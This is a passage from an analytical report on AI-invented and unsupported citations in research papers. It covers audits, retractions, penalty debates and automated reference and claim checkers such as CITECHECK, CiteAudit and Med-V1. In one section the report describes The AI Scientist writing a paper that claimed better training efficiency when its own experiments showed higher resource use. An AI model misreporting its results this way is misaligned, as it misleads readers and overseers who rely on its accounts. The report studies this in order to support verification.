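The *Lancet* figure is best treated as a minimum, made up of cases that anyone can look up. Zhao and colleagues estimate the total, and their figure could be too high or too low. *Nature*'s analysis, mentioned in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), suggested that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid references. That fits the higher estimate better, although it covers more than biomedicine.

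### Checking by hand

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on computational linguistics. Their software flagged 2,950 papers with references to arXiv or ACL papers whose titles had no close match in several databases. The researchers then searched for the cited works themselves to confirm each case.

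Only 295 of the flagged papers, one in ten, had an invented reference. In most of the others, the software had misread the PDF or failed to match a real title. Only 5% of papers with a single suspicious reference had an invented one, compared with 77% of papers with four or more. An automatic count without a human check or an earlier baseline could therefore be badly wrong.

Twenty of the 295 papers were from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences, 3.7% of papers were affected, or 370 per 10,000, which is ten times the rate in the *Lancet* letter for early 2026. The gap may partly reflect researchers' heavy use of language models in this field and Sakai and colleagues' broader definition, which includes references that resemble a real work but get at least two important details wrong. Still, the result shows that a rate can remain high after checking by hand. The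 safety and alignment of language models was one of the areas with a relatively high share of affected papers.

### What happens to the researchers

*PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, retracted a commentary about the ageing brain on 6 July 2026, nine months after publishing it. Most of the commentary's dozen or so references do not appear in public databases. According to *谁的锅？* ("Whose Fault?"; 李 and 梅, 2026), the commentary's authors said they had used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and had not checked the result.

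If that account is right, the authors started with real papers, and the tool replaced them with invented ones. A language model that does not look up an identifier can only guess which paper it belongs to. Ordinary reference software would have fetched the correct record. Another reason for the retraction was that the commentary had an AI-generated figure, which the journal's rules prohibit.

In December 2025, a journal retracted a paper on forty years of changing fertility in Hong Kong, about two months after publication, because AI had invented some of its references. The first author was a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong, which said the student would go through its disciplinary process. The corresponding author, a professor, asked for the retraction and gave up his post as associate dean.

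The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper by an American high-school student in May 2026. The student had used AI to find and understand sources and did not verify them before submitting the paper. In the retraction notice, the journal also cited evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review, but it declined to explain further.

Most affected papers have had no such consequences. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers in the *Lancet* audit, according to *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, an announcement from the University of Eastern Finland, a co-author's institution. The other 45 or so of the 2,810 papers had received a correction, a retraction or some other response.

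Experienced researchers also make this mistake. Topaz told 林 that he began the audit after an AI tool he was using to polish a commentary added an invented reference. He knew the risk and had checked all the references, but he missed the invented one and a journal editor noticed it. In another case, the editors of a journal on higher education co-wrote an editorial with 31 references. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that at least nine of these did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors.

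Invented citations can also credit researchers with work they never wrote, and most of those researchers probably never find out. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed the scholar Sarah Richardson about an invented citation involving her work. She had seen such citations in her students' essays but did not expect to hear about one from an editor.

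### Rules, and disagreement about penalties

*PNAS* holds authors fully responsible for anything AI generates in their papers and requires them to verify it. A spokesperson for the *Science* journals told the news site STAT that the journals already check references with automated tools and had found no invented ones in their published papers. arXiv's moderation is not designed to audit reference lists. Topaz and colleagues want every publisher to run automated reference checks before peer review and to screen older papers as well.

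Courts faced the same problem earlier and have gone further in responding to it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on legal research tools, describes sanctions against lawyers who cited cases that do not exist or do not support their argument. California requires its courts to have a policy on generative AI that deals with hallucinated output, and its State Bar has proposed making lawyers verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A public tracker has recorded 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

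Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties for conference papers. They point out that an author can pick up an invented reference without using AI. Google Scholar had an entry for a nonexistent 2024 paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from an ACL conference, and at least two papers have cited it. They argue that reviewers accepted the affected papers for their contributions, and that conferences should provide checking tools before submission and encourage corrections afterwards. They still think the affected papers' authors should have consulted the original sources.

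*Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* takes a harder line, arguing that inventing citations may be misconduct when the citations function as data. Research misconduct usually means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. An invented citation is not plagiarism, because it takes nobody's work, and it does not normally count as fabricated data, because citations are not normally data. Review articles are perhaps the clearest exception, since the studies they cite are their evidence.

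These positions are compatible if the penalty depends on how the paper used the reference. An invented reference in a list of six background papers needs a correction, but a review whose conclusion depends on an invented reference may need to be withdrawn.

Neither a search tool nor a threat of punishment addresses real sources that do not support the statements they are cited for. *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction* proposes that authors submit a short note explaining how the cited sources support a few of their most important claims, which would keep the reviewers' task manageable. The article gives particular attention to commentaries on medical ethics, which make forceful claims but often get less scrutiny than research papers.

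### Measured harm and feared harm

The documented harms are retractions, lost posts, false credit, extra work for editors, and damage to the databases people use to check references. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of titles that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. A careful author who looks up such a title may conclude the work is real.

Harm to patients is still mainly a fear. Laura-Maria Peltonen, a co-author of the *Lancet* letter, calls the findings alarming for patient safety because clinical guidelines rely on the studies they cite being real. In *Citation integrity in the AI era*, Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) warn that invented or unsupported citations could distort risk estimates and treatment recommendations for gut and liver diseases.

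The most direct evidence concerns the urinary surgery paper with 18 invented references. The University of Eastern Finland reports that other articles have cited some of these, and that they appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. But a systematic review combines results taken from each study, and a nonexistent study has none, so an invented reference is more likely to support a background statement than to change the combined result. The danger would be greater if reviewers also used a language model to extract the results, because it could invent those too.

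The fear that AI systems will build on one another's errors also has plausible mechanisms but little evidence of their effects. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers train language models on the same open-access papers, so future models may learn today's invented references. Sakai and colleagues worry about agents that automatically collect references from databases with false entries. Hirsch and colleagues have shown that a false claim can acquire real citations as it passes between agents within one system. Nobody has yet measured how much training on invented references, or collecting them automatically, worsens the scientific literature.

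### Should precision and hallucination count as safety measures?

If answer precision and hallucination rates are treated as measures of safety, developers would be expected to report them before release and to delay a system that does badly. Otherwise, users can weigh them against price and speed, like any other measure of quality, and journals can deal with the errors.

One argument for calling citation errors a safety problem is that users are unlikely to notice them. Topaz and colleagues found that the invented references were on topic, correctly formatted and plausibly dated. Unsupported citations are even harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues also argue that science is the best case for catching errors, because it has catalogues of papers, strong citation norms and several layers of review. If most invented references get past these checks, errors probably go unnoticed more often in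 clinical notes and policy reports, which have no comparable catalogue to check against.

Another argument is that people trust these systems too much. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that retrieval has made answers more accurate, but that the way people use the tools still encourages them to assume a polished answer is correct. Double-checking can also take up the time the tool saved. A lower error rate therefore doesn't guarantee less harm, because users who check less can miss more errors overall. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10% of a system's citations are bad and users catch nine in ten of those, so 1% of all citations are bad and go unnoticed. In a newer version only 2% are bad, but users have relaxed and catch one in five, so 1.6% are bad and go unnoticed. How much citations increase trust is still largely untested.

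Once a wrong answer is in a published paper, it also harms people who did not choose to use the tool. This is a good reason for developers to take some responsibility for these errors, whether or not they call them a safety problem.

One argument against calling this a safety problem is that wrong citations were common long before language models. Baethge and Jergas estimated an 8.0% rate of serious quotation errors in medical articles, about 30 times the 0.27% of references in PMC that Zhao and colleagues think were invented. The two rates have different denominators, but the older problem is clearly much larger, and journals have treated it as quality control. Supporters of the safety label can reply that the old rate has been flat for decades while the new one is rising fast, and that language models add unsupported citations as well as invented references.

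In a commentary on the *Lancet* letter, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara hold authors accountable for the whole manuscript, including the references. The *PNAS* case supports them, since a few minutes of checking would have prevented it. But the maker still has a duty to build a safe product, just as carmakers have to test the brakes even though drivers are responsible for how they drive. Even a careful author can miss an invented reference, as Topaz's experience and the false entry in Google Scholar show.

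A more technical objection is that safety tests in science usually measure something else, such as whether a model will help with a hazardous request or knows enough biology to be dangerous. A preparedness report on Meta's Code World Model included LitQA2, where a high score can be a warning sign because it suggests that the model could help someone misuse the literature. In a literature assistant, a high score on the same questions is desirable. Combining hazard and reliability in one safety score would let a developer offset dangerous knowledge with accurate citations. This is a strong argument for reporting them separately, but not for leaving out reliability.

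A hallucination rate also doesn't measure severity. It counts an invented background reference in a linguistics paper the same as a wrong dose in an answer to a doctor, though the case for calling the error a safety problem is strong for the dose and weak for the reference. Labenbacher and colleagues had good reason to treat citations of retracted studies as a patient safety issue, but that doesn't make every citation error one. A useful safety measure would count wrong answers that someone could act on before anyone checks them, and would also report refusals.

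Models may also be inventing fewer references. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated Walters and Wilder's 2023 experiment and found that recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent references, though some others still do. It classes the original finding as "expired", meaning that no more than a fifth of the effect remains. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references, so a fifth of that would still be 11%. The experiment also used undergraduate essay topics, and hallucinations in niche subjects had weakened but not expired. But *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

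Neither large audit can settle this yet, because their data end in August 2025 and February 2026. Papers written with the models of late 2026 will mostly reach journals in 2027. If the rate of invented references in new papers falls then, better models, better checking or both could explain it. If the rate keeps rising while the leading models improve, the likely causes are wider use, older or cheaper models, and references that authors copy from published papers.

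## 2026: checking references and claims at scale

Reference lists are too long for editors and reviewers to check by hand, so several groups released software for the task in 2026. Existence checkers search publication catalogues for the cited work, and support checkers compare a statement with the work it cites.

Suppose a manuscript states that "daytime naps improve recall and attention in people over 65" and cites an (invented) article called "Daytime naps and memory in older adults". An existence checker uses only the reference, which it splits into title, authors, year and other details. It then searches several databases for the title and compares the closest record with the reference. If no record is close enough, it flags the reference.

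A support checker first splits the sentence into two claims, one about recall and one about attention, and finds the passages in the article most relevant to each. It then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. If the article reports better recall but no measurement of attention, the checker should label the first claim "supported" and the second "not addressed".

Confirming that a cited paper exists does little to show that it supports the claim. In a study of medical citations, Jin and colleagues told GPT-4o and GPT-5 to cite papers by PubMed identifier alone. Every identifier matched a real record, but 96.3% of GPT-4o's cited claims and 85.7% of GPT-5's had no support in the cited paper.

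### How existence checkers match a reference

Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, describes a free website that searches up to three databases. It begins with Crossref. If the match is poor or details such as the authors disagree, it also searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, an open catalogue that combines several sources. It compares titles with this formula:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one title into the other) ÷ (length of the longer title)

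An edit adds, removes or changes one character, and the tool ignores capitals and punctuation. Suppose the closest record for the nap reference is "Daytime naps and memory in younger adults". Turning "older" into "younger" takes 4 edits and the longer title has 35 letters, so the similarity is 1 − 4/35, or 89%. Suppose instead that the article does exist, but the manuscript left out the subtitle, "a randomised trial". The subtitle has 16 of the full title's 49 letters, so the similarity is 67%, which is lower than the score for the wrong article.

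Comparing authors helps with such cases. When the titles are more than 80% similar but the authors are less than 90% similar, CheckIfExist takes the difference between the author score and 100, and subtracts half of it from the title score. If none of the authors match, the score for the article on younger adults drops from 89 to 39 out of 100, before further deductions.

*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model to a similar series of searches. The model compares the reference with the closest record found, rather than judging from memory whether the work exists, and gives a score from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7.25 counts as an exact match, a score below 1.25 as an invented reference, and anything in between as a real work with some wrong details. If a link or arXiv number leads to a real paper with a very different title, the model reviews the verdict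 in a second call.

That last step addresses a known type of error. Rao and colleagues describe an analysis by Ansari of 100 invented references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Of these, 66 were entirely made up, 27 altered some details of a real work, and 4 attached a real identifier to the wrong work. A real identifier leads to a working page, so a checker has to compare that page with the reference to catch the last type, although Rao and colleagues argue that checking web addresses would catch every type.

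CITECHECK chose the correct one of its three verdicts for 88.9% of 792 test references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.1% from memory and 83.2% with web search and 27 worked examples. CITECHECK identified invented references almost perfectly, and its main difficulty was telling correct references from those with small errors.

However, the invented references may have been unusually easy to detect. Khajavi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini corrupt real physics references and told it to put made-up names in the invented titles. One title was "Temporal Dynamics of Quantum Gravitational Waves Using the HelioTrace Method", which is unlike any title in a database. Physics also has unusually good coverage, since 85% of the original references led to arXiv.

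*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of agents to check references. One extracts the reference from the PDF, and another looks for a close match among references the system has already verified. If there is none, the system searches the web, then Google Scholar and publishers' sites. A language model compares the results with the reference and labels it real or fake. The system allows for different name formats and for preprints later published in a journal. Otherwise, a reference with one wrong field is labeled fake, even if the paper exists and the only error is a co-author's name.

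An editor would want to treat that paper differently from one that does not exist. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) therefore tests how well checkers assign three verdicts and identify which field of a reference is wrong, because a wrong title and a wrong DOI need different corrections. Its test set includes 807 references from 647 submissions that ICLR 2026, another AI conference, rejected for fabricated references.

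### Real references that fail the check

Shi and colleagues tested their system, six general-purpose models and GPTZero, a commercial checker. One test set had 2,889 correct and 467 faulty references from real manuscripts and other sources. The other had 3,586 correct references and 2,500 that the researchers had corrupted. The table leaves out three open models, which caught far fewer of the faulty references from real manuscripts.

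| | Faulty references caught (real manuscripts) | Correct references wrongly flagged (real manuscripts) | Correct references wrongly flagged (corrupted set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 95% | 5% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 26% | 94% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% | 0% |

CiteAudit did best, but its developers chose the references and wrote the labels. False alarm rates varied so much between the two sets of references that a rate measured on one collection is a poor guide to another. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the correct references in one set and nearly half in the other, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on the set where GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms. Shi and colleagues found that such models do not reliably search even when told to, which may explain part of the variation.

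In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, an independent test with less encouraging results, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five free tools on three scholarly documents. They had checked all 104 references by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong authors, wrong DOIs and works they could not verify.

| | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
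|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Every tool wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the real references. Badalova and Mayr attribute this to errors in extracting references from PDFs, gaps in the databases and incomplete records. Some tools also have a narrow purpose. HalRef is designed for the page layout of computational linguistics papers. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a tool that runs offline on a laptop in seconds, but the tool's local databases mainly cover computer science and nearby fields. Three documents are too few to rank the tools, but the results show that a flag alone is weak evidence that a reference is fabricated.

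### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better checker would produce mostly false alarms, because invented references are rare. Suppose that 0.3% of references are invented, close to what Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central and arXiv in 2025, and that a checker catches 95% of those and wrongly flags only 1% of real ones. Out of 100,000 references:

- 300 are invented, and the checker flags 285 of them
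- 99,700 are real, and the checker flags 997 of them

Of the 1,282 alarms, 285 are right, or 22%. The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = b × c ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of references that are invented, c is the share of those that the checker catches, and f is the share of real references it wrongly flags. When b is small, f matters far more than c. If the checker caught every invented reference, only 23% of its alarms would be right. If it halved its false alarms instead, 36% would be.

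CiteAudit caught 95% of faulty references from real manuscripts but wrongly flagged about 5% of correct ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 5,100 of every 100,000 references, and only about 1 in 20 of the references it flagged would be faulty. RefChecker wrongly flagged 51% of the real references in its small test. If that rate held generally, fewer than 1 in 150 of the references it flagged would be faulty.

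The share of the hypothetical checker's alarms that are right also depends on how common invented references are in the papers a journal checks. Zhao and colleagues put the rate at 2.2% among manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, and at that rate 68% of the alarms would be right. Across the whole *Lancet* audit, which covered papers from 2023 to early 2026, only about 0.004% of the references checked were invented. At that rate, 0.4% of the alarms would be right.

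Journals judge whole papers, and the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the reference list. If a paper has 50 real references and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. A journal that rejected every paper with a flag would turn away about two in five such papers. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it would turn away more than nine in ten. In practice, false alarms cluster in papers that cite many old books or foreign-language works, so fewer papers would be affected than if the errors were independent, but those papers would come disproportionately from fields that databases cover badly.

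Checking references accurately matters because researchers may be penalized for fake ones. Badalova and Mayr cite a *Nature* report that arXiv plans to ban researchers who use hallucinated references. They also report that the ACL 2026 conference found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers during its final checks. GPTZero cautions users that its own checker provides evidence but is not infallible.

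A checker can save a lot of work even if most of its alarms are false. With the hypothetical checker, a journal would look up 1,282 references instead of 100,000 and miss only 15 invented ones. At five minutes each, the lookups would take about 107 hours instead of more than 8,000. The sensible procedure is for a person to look up each flagged reference and ask the author for a copy or a link before making any accusation. An author who has read the work can usually provide one quickly.

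A second automatic check could shorten the list further. If it kept 95% of the true alarms and dismissed 90% of the false ones, 271 true and 100 false alarms would remain, so 73% of the remaining alarms would be true. But this assumes that the second check uses different evidence, because two tools that search the same databases will both fail to find the same obscure book.

Speed is a smaller obstacle. CiteAudit took 11 seconds to check ten references. CITECHECK's searches took almost 9 seconds per reference. Invented references took 13 seconds because the tool tries every source before it stops. At almost 9 seconds per reference, a journal could check a 50-reference manuscript in about seven minutes.

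### Small support checkers and large judges

Developers can train a small model solely to check whether a passage supports a statement, or they can instruct a large general-purpose model to do it. The small model is often called an entailment model, because "entail" means to logically support, and the large one is called a model judge. Judges need no special training and can explain their verdicts, but each check costs more.

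Jin and colleagues at the US National Library of Medicine built Med-V1, a small claim-checking model with 3 billion parameters. It comes in two versions, one based on Meta's Llama and one on Alibaba's Qwen. Given a claim and a paper's title and abstract, it returns an explanation and a score from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement). A score of 0 means that the paper does not settle the matter.

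Training the model required many examples, and hiring experts to label them would have been expensive. The researchers instead took a million PubMed papers and had GPT-4o-mini write two claims for each, one that the paper supported and one that it contradicted. A search program then found ten related papers for every claim. Real citations often lead to a paper on the right subject with the wrong finding, so the model has to learn to distinguish papers that support a claim from those that only share its subject.

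GPT-4o-mini scored all of these pairs. When a claim received mixed verdicts, two other models also scored its pairs. The researchers kept a pair only if two of the three models gave the same score and the third was within one point. This left 1.5 million examples. The researchers first trained Med-V1 to imitate the scores and explanations, then trained it further with a reward of 0.5 × (2 − the distance from the right score). An exact answer earned 1 point, an answer two steps away earned 0, and an answer at the opposite extreme earned −1.

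The researchers tested Med-V1 on 14,274 claims from five sets of biomedical questions, with three possible labels: supported, contradicted and not enough information.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small models before training | 51.1% and 51.5% |
| Med-V1 (two versions) | 72.8% and 73.2% |
| Large models, including GPT-5 | 71.7% to 73.6% |

Med-V1 matched models many times its size. On the set most similar to citation checking, it scored 74.8% and 73.3%, compared with 70.3% for GPT-5.

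Some of the apparent errors behind the 73% accuracy were faults in the test. Two annotators reviewed 100 errors from each version of Med-V1 and judged that 68 of one version's and 71 of the other's occurred because the claim was unclear or the model's answer was also acceptable. Their review probably makes Med-V1 look somewhat too good, because they could see the model's reasoning, which may have swayed them, and they checked only its supposed errors. Some of the answers counted as correct may have matched a wrong label.

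Whether large models are too expensive for routine checking, as Jin and colleagues consider them, depends on how many claims need checking. At the prices Shi and colleagues list for GPT-5.2, checking a claim against an abstract and writing a short explanation would cost roughly 0.4 cents (assuming about 750 input tokens and 180 output tokens). A journal could easily afford this for its own papers. Checking one claim for each of the 111 million references in the audit by Zhao and colleagues would cost over $400,000, and much more if the model read full papers or reasoned at length. Small models are most useful for jobs of that size.

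### Unsupported citations in clinical guidelines

To audit clinical practice guidelines, Jin and colleagues collected 6,152 articles published between 2015 and 2025 and extracted about 57,000 statements that each cited a single source.

Med-V1 rated 54% of the statements as fully or partly supported and 5%, about 2,700, as contradicted. It rated the remaining 41% as neutral, which often means only that the abstract did not mention the point. Two annotators reviewed 100 of the supposed contradictions and confirmed 32. The other 68 included mistakes by the model, badly worded claims, and cases where the abstract had too little information.

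Of the 32 confirmed errors, 17 concerned the effects of treatments and 8 concerned risks or causes of disease. One guideline stated that exercise before knee replacement improved patients' physical function 12 weeks after surgery. The cited trial, a small pilot study, had found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks. A doctor who relied on the citation would think the trial had found the opposite of its result. A guideline's advice may still be right despite a confirmed error, since other studies may support it.

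If 32% of all the flagged statements were wrong, there would be about 860 such errors, or 1.5% of all statements. This estimate is rough because the sample had equal numbers of strong and partial contradictions and the full set did not. It is also not comparable with the 8.0% rate of serious quotation errors that Baethge and Jergas estimated for medical articles, because their figure includes sources that do not address the claim, and nobody reviewed the guideline statements that Med-V1 rated as neutral.

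The audit also illustrates the base-rate problem. Two out of three alarms were not confirmed as errors, even though Med-V1 performs about as well as the best models. But without the model, someone would have had to read 57,000 statements to find the same errors.

### Repairing answers

A literature assistant could use a support checker to correct its answer before anyone reads it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, August 2026) compared three ways of doing this. The comparison used RAGTruth, a collection of model answers based on supplied documents, in which people have marked every unsupported passage. The answers include news summaries, descriptions of businesses and replies to everyday questions, but are not about science.

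A trained detector flagged 916 of the 2,700 test answers as containing unsupported content. The system split those answers into 7,926 claims, and a second model, the verifier, estimated the probability that the document supported each one. The system then repaired claims with a probability below 50%. One method deleted the claim, another replaced it with a sentence from the document, and the third rewrote it. If a replacement or rewritten claim failed a further check, the system tried a simpler method, with deletion as the last resort.

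For example, one answer stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The document supported the possible 15-year prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed both facts, while rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison." Replacement sometimes made serious errors. In a restaurant description, it replaced a claim about the ambience with a complaint about the menu.

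Three model judges then looked for unsupported content in the results.

| | Unchanged | Delete | Replace | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62% | 72% | 79% |
| Answers with unsupported content, according to Qwen | 94% | 54% | 62% | 65% |
| According to Llama | 91% | 65% | 69% | 71% |
| According to Gemma | 99% | 95% | 96% | 98% |

All three judges ranked deletion first and rewriting last, but deletion also removed the most text. Mulakkayala and colleagues point out that a system can score as well as its developers like on this measure by deleting enough text. They did not test which version readers would find more useful.

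Repair also changed about 147 of the 1,757 answers that people had marked as clean, or 8%. The detector had wrongly flagged 176 clean answers, and repair changed 83.5% of those. The system left the other 1,581 alone. When repair deleted claims from a clean answer, it removed an average of 2.7.

The verifier caused much of this damage. It caught 86% of the unsupported claims that the researchers could match to the human marks, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. With a stricter cut-off, which flagged only claims with less than a 10% chance of being supported, still only 46% of its flags were correct, and it caught fewer of the unsupported claims.

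These models are old and fairly small, so current ones may do much better. They could still delete good text, though, which could be serious in a literature review. Suppose an answer states that naps improved recall, then adds that the effect disappeared in people with dementia. If the checker wrongly deletes the second claim, the answer becomes more misleading, even though every remaining statement has support. Marking doubtful claims instead of deleting them avoids this. *HallucinationHunter*, a system that links each claim to a segment of the source, can mark or delete claims, and its developers report better factuality on RAGTruth and three other tests. For scientific answers, marking seems the better default, with deletion reserved for claims that a person has checked.

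### Linking every main claim to its evidence

Claims are easier to check when the answer shows which passage each one came from. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for research agents called claim-level auditability. Every key claim would link to specific evidence rather than just cite a 30-page article, and the link would record whether that evidence supports or contradicts the claim.

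They argue that writing reports has become cheap, so the main cost is now in tracing what each claim rests on. Their proposed standard has four measures:

- Provenance coverage: how many of the claims have linked evidence
- Provenance soundness: whether the evidence really supports them
- Contradiction transparency: whether the report shows conflicting evidence
- Audit effort: how much work it takes to check a claim

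Coverage and soundness resemble citation recall and citation precision. Contradiction transparency and audit effort measure things that most tests of literature assistants leave out. A report could cite ten trials that found a benefit from napping, support every sentence, and never mention the two that found none. It would do well on coverage and soundness but badly on contradiction transparency. Audit effort matters because readers are unlikely to check links that each take ten minutes to follow.

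Many agents already keep logs of their searches and actions, but Rasheed and colleagues think these are not enough. They give the example of The AI Scientist, a system that plans experiments and writes papers. In one task, the goal was to reduce the computing resources needed to train a model without losing accuracy. The system's method raised accuracy but used more resources, and its paper still claimed improved training efficiency. A complete log would contain every experiment, but it would not connect the efficiency claim to the measurements that contradicted it.

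They also want agents to check these links while writing instead of afterwards. Singh and Pawar's study of planted errors supports this, since corrections after each agent removed far more errors than a single check at the end. But the links can still be wrong. If the same model writes a claim, chooses the passage and labels it as support, it can make the same mistake at all three steps.

### How far to trust a model judge

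The most worrying possibility is that judges share the errors of the models they grade. Two models trained on similar text may both tend to say that a drug works, and both may treat a paper as supporting that claim when it does not. The repair study provides weak evidence of this. The verifier and one of the judges were the same Qwen model, and that judge's scores showed the largest improvement from deletion, 39 percentage points, compared with 26 for Llama and 4 for Gemma. The evidence is weak because Gemma found fault with nearly every answer, which left little room for its scores to improve.

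Using judges from several companies reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Jin and colleagues' panel of three models matched the labels agreed by human annotators in 74 of 100 cases, and the best single model matched in 73. A vote removes errors that only one model makes, but not errors that all of them share. Some judges also don't show the expected favouritism. In the OpenBioRQ audit, GLM-5.1 rated its own citations the worst.

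People who use a judge to estimate an error rate can correct for its mistakes if experts have graded a sample. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. If it flags 20% of the claims in a report, the true rate is

(0.20 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.125

or 12.5%. This correction does not show which claims are bad, and it works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the new material. The large swings in false alarms between the two CiteAudit test sets are a reason to grade a new sample for each use.

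But experts do not always agree on what counts as support. Jin and colleagues had three people with biomedical training score 100 claims on the five-point scale and then settle their differences by discussion. Their original scores matched the agreed ones in only 54, 57 and 69 cases. The model panel matched in 74, but the sample included only claims on which the models had largely agreed, which were probably easier for models. With three broad labels, the annotators matched the agreed label in 73 to 78 cases and the panel in 87.

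Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fully a source supports a claim, and less about whether it supports or contradicts the claim. Developers can deal with this by reporting partial support separately and by publishing how often experts agree with one another. Without that rate of agreement, readers can't tell whether a judge that agrees with experts 75% of the time is as good as another expert or much worse.

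Pairs of judges in the repair study scored between 0.07 and 0.48 for agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The judges also found unsupported content in 74%, 78% and 98% of the answers that people had marked as clean. The detector had already misclassified all of these answers, so they were harder than usual, but the result shows that "a model judge checked it" can mean little without further detail.

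Lack of access to full text is a more practical limit. Med-V1 uses only titles and abstracts, so it can label a claim unsupported when the evidence is in a table in the paper. A checker should report such cases as "could not check" and not count them as failures. In the OpenBioRQ audit, rechecking a sample against full text barely changed the rate of citations to the wrong paper, so abstracts may be adequate for finding citations to unrelated work, but much less so for checking a dose or a subgroup result. Journals, unlike independent auditors, can ask authors for the passage behind each of their main claims, since authors should have access to the papers they cite.

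Even a perfect support checker would not establish that a claim is true, because the source may be wrong. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that Med-V1 does not assess a study's design, its risk of bias or how widely its results apply. Someone who knows the field still has to judge those. Links between claims and evidence make that judgment easier to act on. For example, if a researcher discovers that the analyst in a nap trial swapped the groups' labels, anyone with those links can find every claim that depends on the trial.
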